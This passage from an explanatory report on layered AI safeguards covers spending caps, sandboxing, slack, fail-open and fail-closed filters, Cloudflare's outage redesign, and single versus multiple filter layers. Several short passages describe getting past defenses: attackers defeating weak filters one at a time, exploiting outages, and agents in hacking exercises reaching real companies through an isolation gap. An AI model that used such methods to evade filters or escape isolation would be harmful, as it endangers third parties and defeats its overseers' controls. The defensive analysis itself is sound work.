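Lowering the cap from 10,000 units to 100 cuts the average loss from 199 units to 19, even though incidents happen just as often.

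Isolation limits what an agent can reach. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions for dangers such as mass file deletion. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may still allow some risky actions and recommends using the mode in isolated environments.

Reversible actions limit how long the damage lasts. In the February outage, Cloudflare's engineers restored about 800 of the 1,100 withdrawn address blocks within two and a half hours by announcing them again. The other 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and restoring those took more than five hours. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a circuit breaker that would stop any process from withdrawing or deleting addresses too quickly or too broadly.

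These measures make agents less useful, since legitimate work sometimes needs a large payment or a permanent deletion. The limits also have to apply to totals, or an agent could cause a large loss through many small payments. A cap enforced outside the model works almost by definition, but only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic's hacking exercises, for example, reached real companies because the isolation had a gap. Caps are also much less useful for harmful information, because once someone has read instructions for making a weapon, the disclosure can't be undone.

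### Keeping slack

Slack is protection beyond the amount expected to give the best average result. It mainly guards against changes in the hazards and large losses that the developer would otherwise accept. In the forest model, a risk-averse design reduced the yield by less than 2%.

A developer can also hold back some of the budget until real failures appear. In the earlier four-language filter example, suppose the developer initially spends only 90% of the labelling budget, using the square-root split. The planned average loss rises from 1.89 to 2.10. If harmful requests then become equally common in all four languages, the developer can spend the remaining 10% on Swahili and Icelandic. The average loss becomes 7.1, compared with 16.0 if the developer had spent the whole budget on the original plan.

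The reserve helps only if the developer notices the change and has time to respond. Slack built into the system from the start, like the safety margin around Fable 5's classifiers, works immediately but causes more false refusals. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers' bypass reached only into that margin. This is one favorable case reported by the company that designed the margin, so most of the support for slack still comes from models.

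### Failing open and failing closed

Whether a broken layer should fail open or fail closed depends on which costs more while it is down: letting harmful requests through or blocking harmless ones. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $H$ the average harm from letting one of them through, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless request. Failing open causes less harm when

$$hH < (1-h)\,C.$$

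The table applies this to two invented systems during a failure lasting one hour.

| | Chatbot filter | Gate on an agent's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average harm if a harmful request passes | $20 | $20,000 |
| Cost of blocking a harmless request | $0.10 | $1 |
| Expected loss if the layer fails open | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss if it fails closed | $9,990 | $999 |

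The chatbot's filter should fail open and the payment gate should fail closed, even though the same share of requests to each is harmful. If the chatbot's filter fails, the model behind it still refuses most harmful requests, and blocking every request would leave users without answers. Most payments can wait an hour, but money sent to a thief is hard to recover.

The answer for the chatbot changes if a few requests could lead to a catastrophe. If one request in a billion would cause $1 billion of harm, failing open adds $100,000 to the expected loss for that hour. A developer could therefore let a filter for insults fail open and make a filter for biological weapons fail closed, even in the same product.

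Attackers can also affect whether a layer should fail open or closed. Failing open is better for this chatbot only while fewer than about one request in 200 is harmful, and attackers who learn of an outage could push the share above that. They may also be able to cause the outage. If the layer fails closed, attackers who can crash it can stop the whole service, which for the payment gate might mean nobody gets paid on time.

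Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, and an error message in a separate field shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check that field. An application can then fail closed by withholding the answer when it finds the error, but if it never checks, unfiltered answers go through unnoticed.

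Claude Code falls back on human approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session that can't use auto mode starts in manual mode. An unofficial copy of the documentation on the site Arantic adds that after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to ask the user about each action. If no user is present, the session ends.

Handing decisions to a person is safe only if that person catches the dangerous actions. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a developer's blog post on mejba.me, cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. At those rates, replacing the classifier with a person would raise the miss rate from 11% to about 86%, which is close to failing open. People who review only a few unusual actions may do better than people who approve commands all day, so developers should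 test the human fallback as well as the classifier.

### Cloudflare's redesign

After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare applied several of these measures across its large network in a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it gave priority over all other work. It announced on May 1, 2026, a month after the original deadline, that the program was complete.

Cloudflare's main change was to release new settings in stages instead of everywhere at once. It built a tool called Snapstone that bundles changes to settings, manages their gradual release and reverses them automatically if its monitoring detects trouble. Cloudflare also began splitting services into independent copies for different groups of customers. For example, the service that runs customers' own programs has a copy that handles only free accounts and receives each change first, so free customers bear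 more of the risk of a bad update.

The company also reviewed what each important module does when it breaks. Where possible, a module now "fails stale", meaning it keeps using the last settings that worked. If there are none, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service. For example, a bot detector that received an unreadable file would keep using the old one, or let traffic through if it had none. Old settings may miss the newest attacks, but they usually protect better than no settings.

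To keep access controls from slowing repairs again, the company created backup ways to log in to 18 key services. More than 200 staff practiced using them in a drill on April 7, 2026. An attacker could also use these backups to get in, so each one needs its own protection.

Cloudflare collected its engineering rules in a mandatory handbook. AI reviewers check new code against it and flag possible violations for manual review. One rule bans a programming shortcut that, instead of handling an error, crashed the newer proxy in November.

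The program did more than slow updates. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that one of the program's own changes contributed to the February outage. The affected part of the network still applied changes immediately because its move to staged releases was unfinished.

Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system reversed it. This is plausible because the new controls act on the exact steps that failed, but it is the company's own prediction. According to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026), a partial outage on November 26, 2026 affected the customer dashboard and related tools but not stored files or security features on the wider network. This fits the aim of keeping failures small, but one incident can't show that the redesign limited the damage. Seven months without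 an outage as large as November's would also be weak evidence that the program works. If such outages happen once every six years on average, a gap that long would be about 91% likely even if the program had achieved nothing.

AI developers could copy much of this design by releasing a new classifier to a small share of users first, keeping the previous version ready, and making sure engineers can repair the system when their own AI tools are down. These steps address flawed barriers and misdirected protection, which caused Cloudflare's outages.

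Staged release would be less effective against a filter that lets harmful requests through than against a broken website, which produces error messages within seconds. Suppose a new filter handles 1% of the chatbot's traffic for an hour, or 1,000 requests, of which one is harmful. The developer would notice at once if the filter blocked everything, but traffic would look almost normal if it blocked nothing. The developer would have to send known attacks through the new version at every stage to detect the problem.

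Cloudflare's outages also involved no attacker. During a staged release, an attacker could keep exploiting gaps in the old version of a filter, so an urgent repair may justify a faster release. The program is good evidence about how to contain mistakes in updates, but little evidence about whether AI layers will stop attacks.

### Learning from small failures

Most of these measures try to keep failures rare or small. *Position*, the 2025 paper that calls for antifragile AI safety, proposes that developers also use small failures to prepare for larger ones. They would keep testing systems after release, invite outsiders to attack them in simulations or other closed environments, and share what they learn in a public register like the one for software vulnerabilities.

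The proposal measures progress by a gap $\Delta(t)$, which is how far the system falls short of the best feasible one after update $t$. The average gap over $T$ updates is

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t).$$

A system counts as antifragile if this average falls over time and fragile if it rises. But the average can fall while safety gets worse. Suppose the first four gaps are 10, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3.25. If the next gap is 3, the average drops to 3.2 even though the gap has tripled. The measure also doesn't show whether failures caused the improvement, since a system could improve because its developer bought a better classifier. To find out whether they are learning from failures, developers should look at recent gaps separately and compare systems updated using lessons from failures with similar systems that were not.

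The more serious objection is that some failures are too harmful to learn from. A company can survive a leaked test file and fix the gap, but nobody should release a pathogen to test a filter. *Position* accepts much of this and recommends learning only from recoverable failures, with ordinary safeguards kept as a safety net. It concedes that catastrophic mistakes are too rare to provide regular feedback and that attackers may adapt faster than developers learn. It also calls the design of antifragile methods an open problem.

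The proposal therefore depends on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones, which is sometimes true. Anthropic's hacking exercises did limited damage, but they revealed a gap in isolation and a habit of explaining away evidence, and both could do far more harm with a more capable model. But a filter's mistakes on insults may reveal nothing about how it handles content about weapons.

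*Position* supports its call for constant learning with a theorem. In any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken view of the world that leads to catastrophic decisions. The paper concludes that such catastrophes are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem proves only that they are possible. Testing in safe environments is worthwhile even if they are only possible, because a simulated failure does little harm and may reveal something useful.

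### One strong layer or many weak ones

Several independent filters can be harder to get past than one stronger filter, though critics of defense in depth argue that a developer facing a capable attacker should put most of the budget into one very strong layer. Suppose a developer can afford either three filters that each let through one in 100 rewordings of a forbidden request, or one filter that lets through one in 10,000. If the three filters are independent and the attacker tries rewordings at random, the attacker needs about a million attempts to get past all three, compared with 10,000 for the single filter.

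Now suppose the attacker can see which filter blocked each attempt, and can change the request to get past that filter without triggering the others. The attacker then needs about 100 attempts for each weak filter, or 300 in total, while the strong filter still takes 10,000, so the strong filter is now far better. Developers can make weak filters more useful by hiding which one blocked a request, but a patient attacker may still work it out.

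A single layer is also easier to check, because developers can examine one clear argument for its safety instead of several uncertain ones, and fewer interactions can go wrong. If a very small team divides its work among many layers, it might not make any of them good enough to help.

The main argument against relying on one layer is that it may contain a flaw nobody has noticed. Suppose a strong layer misses 0.01% of harmful cases when it works, but there is a 1% chance that a setup error makes it stop nothing. The expected miss rate is then about 1%, almost all of it from the possible error. Three independent layers that each miss 10% when they work, and each have the same 1% chance of stopping nothing, would have an expected miss rate of 0.13%. Putting one of those weak layers behind the strong one would lower the rate to 0.11%.

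The best choice therefore depends on whether a strong layer exists and whether developers can verify it. Developers can often get close to a strong layer for actions by denying an agent the permissions or network access it would need to do harm. No known text filter comes close while still letting through most harmless questions, so developers have more reason to combine several. Even a strong barrier around an agent needs regular checks. For instance, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach the Internet before each run, and the system could refuse to start the agent if the attempt succeeds.
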